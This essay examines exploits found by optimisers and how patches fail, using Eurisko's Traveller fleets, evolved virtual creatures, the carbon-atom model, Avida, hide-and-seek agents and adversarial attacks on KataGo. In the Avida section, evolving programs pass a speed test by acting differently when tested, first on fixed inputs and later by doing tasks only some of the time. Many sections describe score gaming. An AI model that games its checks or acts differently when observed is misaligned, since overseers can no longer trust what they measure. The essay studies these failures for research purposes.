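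The earliest known source is one sentence in *The Nature of Heuristics II*, where Lenat writes that the rule changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One of them involved a ship that, when damaged, fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. He does not say there that Eurisko found the loophole or that any ship used it in the tournament. Neither his main paper, which describes the 1982 fleet, nor Johnson's article, based on an interview two years after the tournament, mentions the loophole. Gladwell, writing 26 years after the first source, describes it as something Eurisko's fleet did.

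The sentence about a ship that fires on itself is one of Lenat's examples of the heuristic that lets one thing fill two roles, since such a ship is both attacker and target. Lenat says his examples come from the actual behaviour of his programs, so Eurisko probably did propose the trick at some point, but we can't tell from this whether the idea reached the final fleet.

Traveller players have questioned whether the trick was legal. In the thread with Pete, a player called mike points out that the published game has no rules for scuttling, which means deliberately sinking one's own ship. He thinks that the tournament must have had extra rules or that a referee invented some. Pete also suspects that a referee decided the matter on the day.

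Housman's draft suggests another explanation. BE adds a note that fleet agility should depend only on ships in the battle line and the reserve line, plus any attacking the enemy's reserves, so abandoned ships would no longer count. Another proposal in the draft would let a ship attack the enemy's reserve line if its agility was at least two higher than the enemy fleet's. The reserves of a fleet with low agility would therefore be easier to attack.

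Suppose a fleet has 90 ships with an agility of 6, and damage reduces one ship's agility to 3. If the slowest ship determines the fleet's agility, that also drops to 3, and enemy ships with an agility of 5 can attack the reserves. When the player abandons the damaged ship, fleet agility returns to 6 and the reserves are safe again. If fleet agility were an average, the damage would lower it only from 6 to about 5.97, and giving up a ship would make no sense. Neither Housman nor BE explains how to calculate fleet agility, but the story makes sense only if one slow ship can hold back the whole fleet.

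A rule on abandonment could therefore have created a loophole very similar to the one Lenat describes, but nobody has shown that the organisers adopted the rule. The rule also does not explain why the ship would fire on itself. A player who can abandon a ship has no reason to destroy it, and Housman's scoring system counts the ship's full original price as a loss either way. Perhaps the organisers adopted the new way of calculating agility but not the rule on abandonment, so that a ship had to sink before it stopped counting. Or perhaps Lenat described abandoning the ship in more vivid terms.

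Pete offers a different reason for wanting a fast fleet. Agility helps a player decide whether the fleets fight at long or short range. He guesses that Eurisko packed the 1982 ships with lasers and energy weapons for short-range combat and destroyed its own slow ships to keep control of the range. He calls this speculation, and nobody can check it without the fleet list.

If Lenat is right that the changes created loopholes, patching a game differs from the robot vacuum cleaner example, where each ban removed one solution and left all the other scores unchanged, so the number of exploits could only fall. A new rule about agility or repairs changes the scores of many fleets at once. Some previously useless designs may become excellent, and the game can have more exploits after the patch than before.

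### How much of the win was Eurisko's

Lenat took 60 percent of the credit for the first win and gives no separate figure for 1982. In his morning reviews, he had already gone over the heuristics that Eurisko reused that year. The fighter that carried itself is an example of his contribution. Eurisko came across it more or less by accident and did not recognise its importance, though Lenat believed that later versions of the program would have rated it highly.

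Lenat's wording also makes it hard to separate his contributions from Eurisko's. He writes that the heuristic on double roles "caused us to consider" using warships as tankers. That could mean that the program suggested the idea, or that Lenat read the heuristic and thought of it himself. He is clearer about the ship with practically no defence, which he says Eurisko designed quickly with the "nearly extreme" heuristic. This is the program's best-supported contribution in 1982.

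Some people have argued that Eurisko's success owed more to the game than to the program, and that almost any program that could simulate many battles and keep the better fleets would have won. Players debate this at length on a later page of *CT Only*. One argues that a battle simulator is easy to write and quickly shows which changes improve a fleet. Another proposes an evolutionary algorithm that would change the sizes of guns and batteries at random and keep the most successful fleets. A third thinks Lenat was more likely to have had help from a club of enthusiasts than to have built a real AI, but offers no evidence for the club.

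Several facts support the sceptics. Fleet design settled most contests, and the 1981 runner-up had apparently found a similar fleet without a program. Many entrants brought fleets they found realistic or attractive, and few had spent weeks on calculations. Housman's complaints about missiles and lone batteries suggest that players could find several of the same loopholes themselves.

But the simulator may be harder to write than it sounds. It has to decide which ships to put in the front line, which to hold back and which enemies to attack. For example, it would need to keep a ship with a huge gun in reserve until the right target appeared. The player who had started writing one admitted that it could not yet complete a round of combat. Another had given the job to a team of undergraduates, who found it too difficult. Rival players in 1981 would also have had only home computers, and one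 participant doubts that these had enough memory to run the simulations.

The second tournament should be a better test of Eurisko than the first. An ordinary search can start from scratch when the rules change, whereas Eurisko was supposed to carry over what it had learned. To find out whether this helped, someone would have to give both programs the 1982 rules and the same computer time, then compare their fleets. Nobody reports doing this in 1982, and the missing rules prevent an exact test now. Lenat said the old heuristics made the difference, which is plausible, but he had no such comparison to support it.

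Lenat's later memories also need some caution. *How David Beats Goliath* mentions "a thousand defenseless and immobile ships", but the published fleet of 1981 had 96 ships, most of them heavily armoured. This description seems to mix the slow ships of the first year with the unarmoured ships of the second. Such a mistake is unsurprising after more than 25 years, but it makes Gladwell's article a poor source for details of either fleet. The accounts from the 1980s deserve more weight, though they also come mainly from Lenat.

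There is little reason to doubt that Lenat won in 1982. He reported the win in a scientific journal soon afterwards, named the place and described a public competition whose other participants could have contradicted him. The evidence for a specific second exploit is much weaker. It consists mainly of the sentence about the ship that sank itself, which leaves unclear who found the trick and whether it contributed to the win. The fast, unarmoured fleet may have exploited other gaps in the new rules, as Lenat says in general terms, but it may also have been a strong design for a game in which speed had become more useful.

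### Why there was no third fleet

When Lenat wrote his main paper, he still expected to compete in 1983. He reports that the next rules would eliminate drop tanks, the external fuel tanks that a ship can discard to become faster. He thought this and other changes would require a complete redesign, and looked forward to the challenge.

Two years after the second win, he gave Johnson a different account. He said the organisers had been very unhappy and had more or less asked him not to return. If he entered and won in 1983, they would discontinue the tournaments. He did not want that, so he withdrew.

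The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Lenat submitted the paper about a month after the 1982 tournament, and the organisers could have approached him later. But Johnson quotes only Lenat on this point. The organisers' threat is also a little strange, because they could have kept the tournament and refused his entry or banned fleets designed by computer. The request may have been less formal than it sounds in the retelling.

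The sequence of patches and exploits stopped because Lenat withdrew Eurisko, whatever the organisers said. The next patch banned drop tanks, and Eurisko never entered a fleet under that rule.

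## Simulated creatures and molecules that exploited repaired physics

The organisers of Eurisko's tournament changed their rules once a year. Researchers who evolve designs in a simulator set both the rules and the scoring, and they can restart the search within hours of a patch. Their field, digital evolution, has produced many stories of exploits, though most are only a paragraph or two long.

### Evolution in a simulator

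In 1994 Karl Sims evolved some of the field's best-known virtual creatures. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small network of simple functions that drove its joints. The simulator tested each creature in a population of typically 300 for about ten seconds of simulated time and scored it on a measure such as speed over the ground. The best fifth survived, and their offspring replaced the rest. About 40 percent of the offspring came from one parent, with random changes, and the others combined two parents.

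A run of 100 generations could take about three hours on a 32-processor computer and produce about 24,000 creatures. Sims could not watch them all, so he inspected the most successful ones at the end of each run.

Sims's experience is one of 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organised the collection to preserve stories that researchers had mostly told each other in person. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists and chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions. The chosen contributors became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand, though some contributors were recalling events from twenty years earlier.

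The anecdotes fall into four groups. Most of the exploits are in the groups about scores that rewarded the wrong thing and searches that exploited bugs. The other two groups cover valid solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resembled living things.

We can't calculate a failure rate from such a collection. The organisers chose the anecdotes because they were surprising, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. A patch that worked at once also makes a duller story than one that failed. But according to the collection, scientific papers usually describe only the final, successful experiments, so many exploits are never published. It proposes a survey of how often researchers in the field are surprised.

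### Towers that fell and towers that somersaulted

Sims first scored walking by a creature's average speed over the ground during the ten-second test. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to get further. A tower 10 metres tall moves its centre about 5 metres when it tips over, for an average of half a metre per second over the ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much, so the search favoured height.

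Sims patched this by letting each creature collapse before the test, running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until its centre of gravity stopped sinking. Without friction, level ground can only push straight up, so a falling body gains no overall horizontal speed. A tower with a broad base could have stayed upright through this stage and thrown itself over during the test, but Sims reported no such creature. His later creatures shuffled, hopped and crawled like inchworms.

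The same source of energy caused trouble again 14 years later. In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, Krčah (2008) built on Sims's method and evolved creatures for walking, swimming, jumping and following a light. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes the jumping work in its fullest account of a failed patch to a simulated creature.

The first score was the greatest height the creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. But some produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was already high.

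Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. A motionless tower now scored nothing, since its bottom block stayed on the ground. The next results included extremely tall creatures whose jumps seemed nearly ten times better than before, but when Krčah watched them, he found that they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air.

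The second score works for a creature that stays upright, because its bottom block is always its lowest part and the height of that block is the gap between the creature and the ground. When a creature turns over, that block ends up on top, and its height is roughly the length of the body. A 70 cm pole that ends up on its head therefore scores about 70 cm, ten times as much as a real jump of 7 cm, and a longer pole scores more.

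The creature's shape also suited the test. The foot would have scored nothing if it had stayed on the ground while the pole tipped over, so the creature had to kick it free. The energy to lift the foot came from the falling head. If the head weighs twenty times as much as the foot, its fall releases twenty times the energy needed to lift the foot the same distance. The creature had this energy from the start because it began the test standing up.

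The table compares three simplified creatures under Krčah's two scores and a third, which takes the height of the creature's lowest part at each moment and keeps the maximum. The jumper has the dimensions from Krčah's experiment, and the other two are invented.

| Creature | Centre of gravity | Block that began lowest | Lowest part at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | about 15 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
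| Motionless tower, 100 cm tall | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Somersaulting pole, 70 cm tall | about 65 cm | about 70 cm | depends on the fall |

In 1994, Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part. A pole standing on its head earns no credit under this measure, but a tall creature might still exploit the measure. The pole could kick off the ground and swing level while its head is still falling. The head takes about a quarter of a second to drop from 70 cm to 35 cm. If the pole is level by then, the whole creature is 35 cm above the ground, five times as high as the real jumper. Letting creatures collapse before the test, as Sims did for walking, would remove most of this advantage.

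The anecdote ends with the somersault. Krčah's slides from a September 2008 conference talk on the experiments list jumping as one of the four tasks, but they do not give the formula for its score or mention the towers or somersaults. They therefore do not show whether a third score followed.

According to the slides, each task had a preset winning score, and Krčah compared methods by how many creatures they tested before one reached it. A run failed if it found no winner among the first 30,000. If somersaults had still earned high scores, they would have counted as wins, and a method that found them quickly would have looked better than one that evolved real jumps. Someone would have had to watch the creatures to notice the problem, because a somersault scored like an excellent jump.

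Krčah's later *Evolution and Learning of Virtual Robots* (2016) reports that for certain problems a search can avoid getting stuck on mediocre solutions if it ignores the goal and looks for any new behaviour. This doesn't solve the problem of exploits, because although such a search has no jumping score to exploit, it would still keep a somersault as long as it was new.

### Carbon atoms in one place

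William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for new arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The algorithm scored each arrangement using the physicists' model of the forces between carbon atoms, and gave better scores to arrangements with lower energy because they are more stable. According to the collection, the physicists had tested this model well.

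The search found arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point. The irritated physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model allowed it.

Both sides had a point, because scientists normally test such a model on arrangements that could exist, and it can be accurate for all of those and still give absurd results elsewhere. The anecdote does not describe the model, but one possible flaw is that it added up an energy for each pair of neighbouring atoms without a strong enough repulsion at very short distances. A buckyball has 60 atoms and 90 bonds between neighbours. If all the atoms sit at one point, every atom is a neighbour of every other, which makes 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. The total energy could then be far lower than that of any real molecule.

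The physicists patched the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point. When the search ran again, it found other arrangements with very low energy that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

This is a clear sequence of exploit, patch and second exploit, and Punch is one of the collection's co-authors. But the anecdote is short and doesn't say when this happened, how the patch worked or which law the second exploit broke. The physicists stopped there, so it is unknown whether one more patch would have been enough or the model had dozens of similar flaws.

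*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* attributes such failures to knowledge that experts take for granted. In another anecdote, an evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system twice as good as two earlier designs that had seemed likely to be the best possible. The new design met the formal specification but included a lens more than 20 metres thick, which nobody had thought to rule out. The anecdote doesn't include a patch, so it's unclear whether a limit on thickness would have led to a usable design.

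### A gripper with no working motor

A ban can also fail because it covers only one of several ways to produce a result. In one experiment, a robot arm had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution for each of many outcomes. The algorithm found ways to push the box, pick it up and throw it into a basket.

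The researchers then disabled the gripper so that the robot could not open or close it, and they expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. But the search found a movement that used the box to force the gripper open. The arm pushed the box towards its base, brought the gripper close and swept it quickly across the table, which wedged the box firmly between the fingers. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

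Two other anecdotes in the collection follow the same pattern. In one, a bug that the designers had not noticed disabled a simulated arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by slowly drawing its elbow away and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. The search took five times as long as before, and the designers found the bug when they investigated the delay.

In the other, researchers used MAP-Elites to find the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk with each possible combination of foot contact. They assumed the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a way for it to turn onto its back and walk on its elbows.

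None of these restrictions was strictly a patch, because nobody had rejected an earlier solution. The researchers disabled the gripper only for a follow-up experiment. But many patches work the same way, by removing the action that produced an unwanted result. This worked when the fusion researchers in the tokamak example took certain coils away from their controller, presumably because the controller had no other way to drive them. A gripper is easier to bypass because anything that pushes hard enough can open its fingers. To keep the robot from holding the box, the researchers would have had to lock the fingers in place.

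### Patches that worked

Sims had to deal with two more exploits, both caused by errors in his simulated physics. When he evolved creatures to swim, some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very fast. According to the collection, his simulator at first used Euler's method, which moves time forward in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step.

This works for slow movements but adds energy to fast ones. For a part that swings back and forth on an ideal spring, each step multiplies the energy by

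1 + (2πfΔt)<sup>2</sup>

where *f* is the number of swings per second and Δt is the length of a step in seconds. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once per second gains about 4 percent in energy each second. A part that swings ten times per second ends each second with about 50 times the energy it had at the start. In real water the part would slow down, but in such a simulator it can drive the creature forward with energy that comes from nowhere.

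Sims's published system used a more accurate method, which estimates the error in each step and shortens the step when the error is too large. This was probably his patch. It applies to any movement that causes a large error, so he did not have to describe twitching or set a speed limit.

The other exploit appeared when he evolved creatures to jump. Some struck two corners of their own bodies together in a particular way, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. According to the anecdote, the creatures eventually evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics after he patched such exploits, but it doesn't include how he fixed this one.

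Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small simulated cells. To save computing time, their simulator based the length of its time steps partly on the number of cells. Bodies with more cells seemed likely to be less stable, so they got shorter steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells and therefore got long steps. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, and the simulator then pushed them out with an upward force. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

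A longer time step can let a cell sink deeper before the simulator pushes back. At one metre per second, a cell moves down one millimetre in a step of a thousandth of a second and ten millimetres in a step of a hundredth. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, a cell that sinks ten times as deep gets a hundred times as much energy from the push.

Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, adjusted the calculation of time steps so that cells sank less, and increased the damping that absorbs energy when a robot touches the ground. The minimum size ruled out the bodies that had used the exploit, but slightly larger robots might still have been able to sink a little. The other two changes reduced the benefit of sinking for robots of any size. The anecdote doesn't separate the effects of the three changes, so we can't tell whether one would have been enough.

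In another anecdote about the same system, robots crawled like inchworms or galloped like horses. They probably came after the patches, though *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* does not give the order.

Two simpler cases also ended after one patch. In the video game NERO, players put up walls so that their robots would evolve to walk around them. During the game's development, the robots evolved a wiggle that took them up the walls by exploiting a bug in the software that ran the game world. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

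In one experiment, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The highest scorers ignored the objects almost completely and ate every second one, because the researchers had always alternated food and poison. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

### Why some patches held

Some of the patches that worked repaired the physics, and others changed the test. Both kinds sometimes failed. The physicists repaired their carbon model and Krčah changed his score, yet both searches found a second exploit.

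A better explanation is that the successful patches removed whatever made the exploit useful. Sims let every creature collapse, so falling towers of many shapes lost their advantage. Random order defeated the strategy of eating every second object, and would have defeated any other fixed pattern. Krčah's second score stopped motionless towers, but creatures could still start the test with a lot of energy from their height. The ban on atoms at the same point may have left other errors in the carbon model, though the anecdote is too brief to confirm this.

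This difference is easier to see in hindsight. Krčah's second score gave zero to every creature that stood still, whatever its size or shape, rather than banning only one kind of tower, and it measured real jumps correctly. But it also gave tall creatures a new reason to somersault, much as Lenat said the 1982 rules created new loopholes in the fleet game. Under the first score, a tall creature gained nothing by turning over, because its centre of gravity was highest at the start.

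The number of good solutions may also matter. Sims's creatures could walk in many ways, so plenty of legitimate designs could score well once falling no longer did. Good jumps seem to have been rarer. Sims found fewer strategies for jumping than for walking or swimming, and Krčah's legitimate jumpers rose only 7 cm, so a tall somersaulting pole could easily beat them. In the carbon search, nobody knew whether there was a new structure to find. If there wasn't, any result that looked like a great improvement had to come from a flaw in the model.

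The two groups also differ in how long the researchers continued. Sims kept repairing his simulator until he got creatures he wanted, while the physicists gave up after one patch. If Sims had stopped when his swimmers began to twitch, his work would look like a failure too. Krčah may belong with the successes if he later found a score that worked.

The successes are less certain than they look, because the anecdotes do not record how closely anyone searched for further exploits. Sims inspected the best creatures from each run, so he would have noticed one that flew or slid across the ground for no visible reason. A creature that walked normally but gained a little speed from a small physics error would have been much harder to spot.

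## Avida organisms that passed a test by playing dead, then by chance

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, once tried to stop a population of evolving programs from copying themselves faster. He tested every new mutant and removed those that had become faster, but the population sped up anyway. His account in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* covers two exploits and two patches and, unlike the story of Krčah's jumping creatures, ends with a patch that worked.

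### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is a virtual world of small computer programs, which researchers call digital organisms. Each organism occupies one cell of a grid, where a simulated processor runs its code. To reproduce, it has to set aside memory, copy its code there one instruction at a time, and split off the copy as a new organism. The copy usually goes into a neighbouring cell and overwrites any organism already there. Some copies contain random mutations, and organisms that copy themselves faster gradually take over the grid.

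The first organism in an experiment can only copy itself. Its descendants can copy themselves faster by using fewer instructions for each copy, or by performing tasks that earn them more processor time. *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) lists nine standard tasks, all logical operations on binary numbers the organisms receive as input. The simplest turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Performing it doubles an organism's *merit*, the number that determines its share of processor time. The most complex compares two numbers digit by digit and multiplies merit by 32.

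An organism's replication rate is roughly its merit divided by the number of instructions it runs to make a copy. Suppose organism A has a merit of 5 and needs 200 instructions, while B has a merit of 10 and needs 400. They reproduce at the same rate, because B runs twice as fast but needs twice as many instructions. If B then evolves the ability to perform the simplest task, its merit doubles to 20 and it reproduces twice as fast as A.

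Sims and Krčah wrote the rules that scored their creatures, but in Avida an organism's score is its replication rate, which researchers do not set in advance. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) explains that they can measure this rate only by running the organism through its life cycle, much as biologists cannot calculate a bacterium's fitness from its genome.

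### Speed and robustness

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve when mutations are frequent. Mutations are harmful on average, so an organism that replicates fast may leave many damaged offspring. A slower one can do better if its code is robust, meaning that mutations seldom damage it.

Ofria also co-wrote *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) with Wilke, Wang and colleagues. They derived 40 pairs of populations from 40 ancestors and gave one population in each pair four times the mutation rate of the other. They confirmed a prediction that selection favours the group of related organisms with the highest average replication rate. According to Caltech's account, a slower but more robust group can therefore beat a faster one when mutation rates are high.

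A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A fast type makes 1.5 copies in the time a robust type makes one, but 80 percent of mutations kill a fast copy and only 30 percent kill a robust one. If 15 percent of copies mutate, the fast type leaves 1.5 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.8) = 1.32 living copies and the robust type leaves about 0.96. If 60 percent mutate, the robust type leaves more living copies than the fast type, 0.82 compared with 0.78.

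In an ordinary Avida run, organisms can evolve to replicate faster and become more robust at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to keep the replication rate from rising.

Ofria's rule directly conflicted with the search. Krčah wanted higher jumps and tried to exclude only false ones, so a creature could still improve its score by jumping properly. Ofria tried to exclude every gain in speed, but faster Avida organisms automatically leave more offspring, so any mutant that became faster and still passed his test had an immediate advantage.

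### Playing dead

Ofria set Avida to pause after each mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and remove the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates remained constant at first but later began to rise.

Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. A mutant that made no copies was not faster than its parent, so it passed. In the main population, it received other numbers and copied itself quickly.

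Mutations sometimes produced a program that behaved differently depending on its inputs. If a fast program was also fast on the test's numbers, Avida removed it, but if it happened to be slow or inactive on those numbers, it survived and multiplied. Over many generations, this was enough to fill the population with programs that "played dead", though none of them intended to deceive anyone.

The collection mentions another digital evolution experiment in which the mutation rate could itself evolve. The rate evolved to zero, which avoided harmful mutations in the short run but prevented the population from adapting later.

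Ofria had told the story of the fixed inputs years before the collection appeared, in a *Discover* magazine article by the science writer Carl Zimmer (2005). The one difference is that the organisms in this version "stopped processing numbers" during the test, which suggests that they skipped their tasks but could still copy themselves at the basic speed.

The difference affects which patch would have worked. Ofria could have caught organisms that stopped replicating by also removing any mutant that produced no offspring in the test. That rule would have missed organisms that only skipped their tasks, because they would have looked like ordinary slow ones. Both kinds may have evolved, but the task-skipping kind fits better with what happened next.

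In *Aliens Invade East Lansing* (2005), Zimmer calls the article the February cover story, so Ofria must have discovered the first exploit by the beginning of that year. The article's account stops at that exploit, with Ofria complaining that he can't get the organisms to stop adapting. He may have made his patches after the interview, or Zimmer may have left them out. The anecdote in the collection is therefore the only source for what happened after the first exploit. Ofria co-wrote the collection, but his account contains no data from the runs.

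### Performing the task half the time

Ofria first patched the test by drawing its inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main population, so that organisms could no longer use them to recognize the test. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise because the organisms had begun to perform the profitable tasks only some of the time. Ofria explains that an organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Those that passed could then replicate faster in the population.

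The random inputs may have made this possible. Suppose a program performs a task only when its first input is odd. If the old test always began with an even number, the program would have passed every time. With random inputs, it would still pass about half the time, so the organisms wouldn't need to evolve a new exploit after the patch.

Ofria could have responded by testing each mutant several times. If an organism performs the task with probability *p* in each test, and passes only when it doesn't perform it, its chance of passing *n* tests is

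(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This assumes that the tests are independent, that *p* stays the same, and that performing the task even once gets the organism removed. The table also assumes that performing the task always doubles the organism's speed and takes no extra time.

| How often it performs the task | Average gain in speed | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
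| Always | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 20% of the time | 20% | 80% | 11% |
| 5% of the time | 5% | 95% | 60% |
| 1% of the time | 1% | 99% | 90% |

An organism that performs the task half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten tests. Most such mutants would fail, but if 10,000 appeared, about ten would pass. Ofria tested organisms only when a mutation occurred, so each survivor could then make exact copies of itself that were not tested.

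An organism that performs the task 5 percent of the time passes all ten tests about 60 percent of the time. Its small advantage compounds over generations. A line of organisms that grows 5 percent more than its rivals in each generation becomes about 130 times as common relative to them after 100 generations. Avida can run through a hundred thousand generations in hours, according to Zimmer.

More tests therefore favour organisms that perform the task less often. A mutant's expected gain is roughly its average gain in speed multiplied by its chance of passing, or *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This is highest when *p* = 1/(*n* + 1), which is 50 percent for one test, 9 percent for ten and 1 percent for a hundred. At these values, the chance of passing every test is at least about 37 percent, however many tests there are.

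The extra tests would still have helped. By the same measure, the best expected gain falls from 25 percent with one test to 3.5 percent with ten and less than 0.4 percent with a hundred. But the gain never reaches zero, and the tests take time. Covert warns that even testing each new organism once during an experiment slows Avida significantly.

### Measuring the rate in the population

For his second patch, Ofria tracked the organisms' replication rates along each line of descent while the experiment was running, and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. He describes this fix as successful.

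Measuring replication in the population itself probably worked because that was where Ofria wanted to control it. The separate test had only sampled an organism's behaviour, so it was reliable only if the organism behaved the same way in the population. That wasn't the case when organisms reacted to the test's numbers, or later when they happened to skip a task during the test. After the change, an organism could keep its measured rate low only by replicating slowly, as he wanted.

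He had already relied on this measurement to find the exploits. The mutants passed the test, and he knew something was wrong only because replication rates in the population were rising. Presumably he tried a separate test first because it could remove a fast mutant before it could reproduce.

Comparing organisms with their ancestors may also have kept replication rates from rising over generations. Suppose the original rate is 100 and a mutant with a true rate of 150 passes the test by luck. If Avida compares the mutant's offspring only with their parent, they can replicate at 150 without breaking the rule. If it compares them with the founder of the line, they are still too fast. Small gains can also add up. If the rule tolerated increases of 1 percent over the parent, the rate could double in 70 steps. Ofria does not specify how far back his comparison went or how much variation it allowed.

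The second patch also applied to any program that replicated too quickly, no matter how it had become faster, including programs Ofria had never seen. In another Avida experiment that Zimmer describes, 23 of 50 populations evolved the ability to compare two numbers, and Ofria found that they all did it in completely different ways. A blacklist of fast programs would have had to cover a similar variety.

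Ofria does not say how long the runs lasted or how many populations there were, so it is unknown how long the patch held. The experiment may never have been published as a study. Covert wrote in 2010 that nobody had done extensive research that disabled whole classes of mutations based on their effects, although Avida could already undo individual mutations.

Covert's own experiments used a similar test for the opposite purpose. He wanted to know whether harmful mutations can help evolution in the long run, so he blocked them in some populations and compared those with ordinary ones. Avida tested each mutant before it entered the population. If the mutation was harmful, Avida either restored the parent's code or tried other mutations, up to a hundred times, until it found an acceptable one. The populations without harmful mutations reached significantly lower fitness, which suggests that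 some harmful mutations had been steps towards better designs.

Covert warned that disabling a class of mutations could trigger "unanticipated responses", and he repeated the experiment with several methods to check for side effects. But his organisms had much less to gain from passing the test wrongly than Ofria's did. A harmful mutant that got through still replicated more slowly than its rivals, so selection would usually remove it. In Ofria's experiment, the mutants that got through replicated faster than their rivals and could spread.

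## Trained game players: hide-and-seek and the repeated defences of a Go program

Ofria wrote both of his patches himself. In a game between two trained players, the opponent can also learn to block an exploit. The designers may not have to notice the exploit, but the flaw that made it possible stays in the game.

Trained game players usually learn by reinforcement learning, which here adjusts a neural network that chooses the player's actions. In *self-play*, the player's opponents use the same network or one that trains alongside it, so both sides improve together.

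### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe training agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, up to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

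The seekers can't move for the first 40 percent of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, at each time step, the hiders earn a point if they are all hidden and lose one if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. Neither side earns anything for using the boxes or ramps.

At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their shelter.

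The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because agents could apply a force to their own bodies even when they weren't standing on the ground. An agent that grabbed the box beneath it and pushed itself forward took the box along. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

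Forts and ramps were legitimate uses of the objects, but Baker and colleagues list surfing among the unwanted behaviours that exploited small inaccuracies in their environment. Hiders could defend against surfing by locking the boxes, but this did not fix the inaccuracy. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence. A designer could have stopped surfing in every game by letting agents push themselves only against the ground.

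The designers did impose one restriction that looks like a patch. Agents lost 10 points if they went too far outside a square 18 metres wide. Some hiders had fled the play area, carrying boxes as shields, so the penalty may have been a response to them. The paper says only that the penalty kept agents in a reasonable space, not whether it was added after the hiders fled. It also mentions exploits of the physics simulation without describing them. Hide-and-seek is good evidence that opponents can learn to block each other's tricks, but it contains no clear case of a designer's patch leading to a new exploit.

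A variant of the game comes closer to testing a restriction. Hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from the seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with boxes. The researchers tried three versions of a penalty for hiders who went near the walls:

| Penalty near the walls | Training before the trick appeared |
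|---|---|
| None | 35 billion samples |
| After the preparation time | 70 billion samples |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion samples |

Under the strictest version of the penalty, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. The penalty was meant to keep hiders close to the food, so its failure to prevent the trap is not surprising. But the trap took four times as much training to find, and anyone who had stopped after 100 billion samples would have concluded that the penalty worked.

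Baker and colleagues think their main game probably has no strategies beyond the six they saw. When they removed the walls and some of the random variation, the agents went through only two to four stages. Those agents never surfed, although nothing suggests the movement rule was different, so an opponent's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw is gone.

### A Go program that lost to weak players

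Go comes closer to a controlled test, because researchers attacked successive versions of the same program and recorded the resources each attack required. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

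KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, learned Go through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead along the most promising lines. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move. With a few thousand visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's training is the optimiser, and KataGo is part of the scorer because its replies decide who wins. A patch is any change to KataGo that stops an attack.

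The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its internal settings. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

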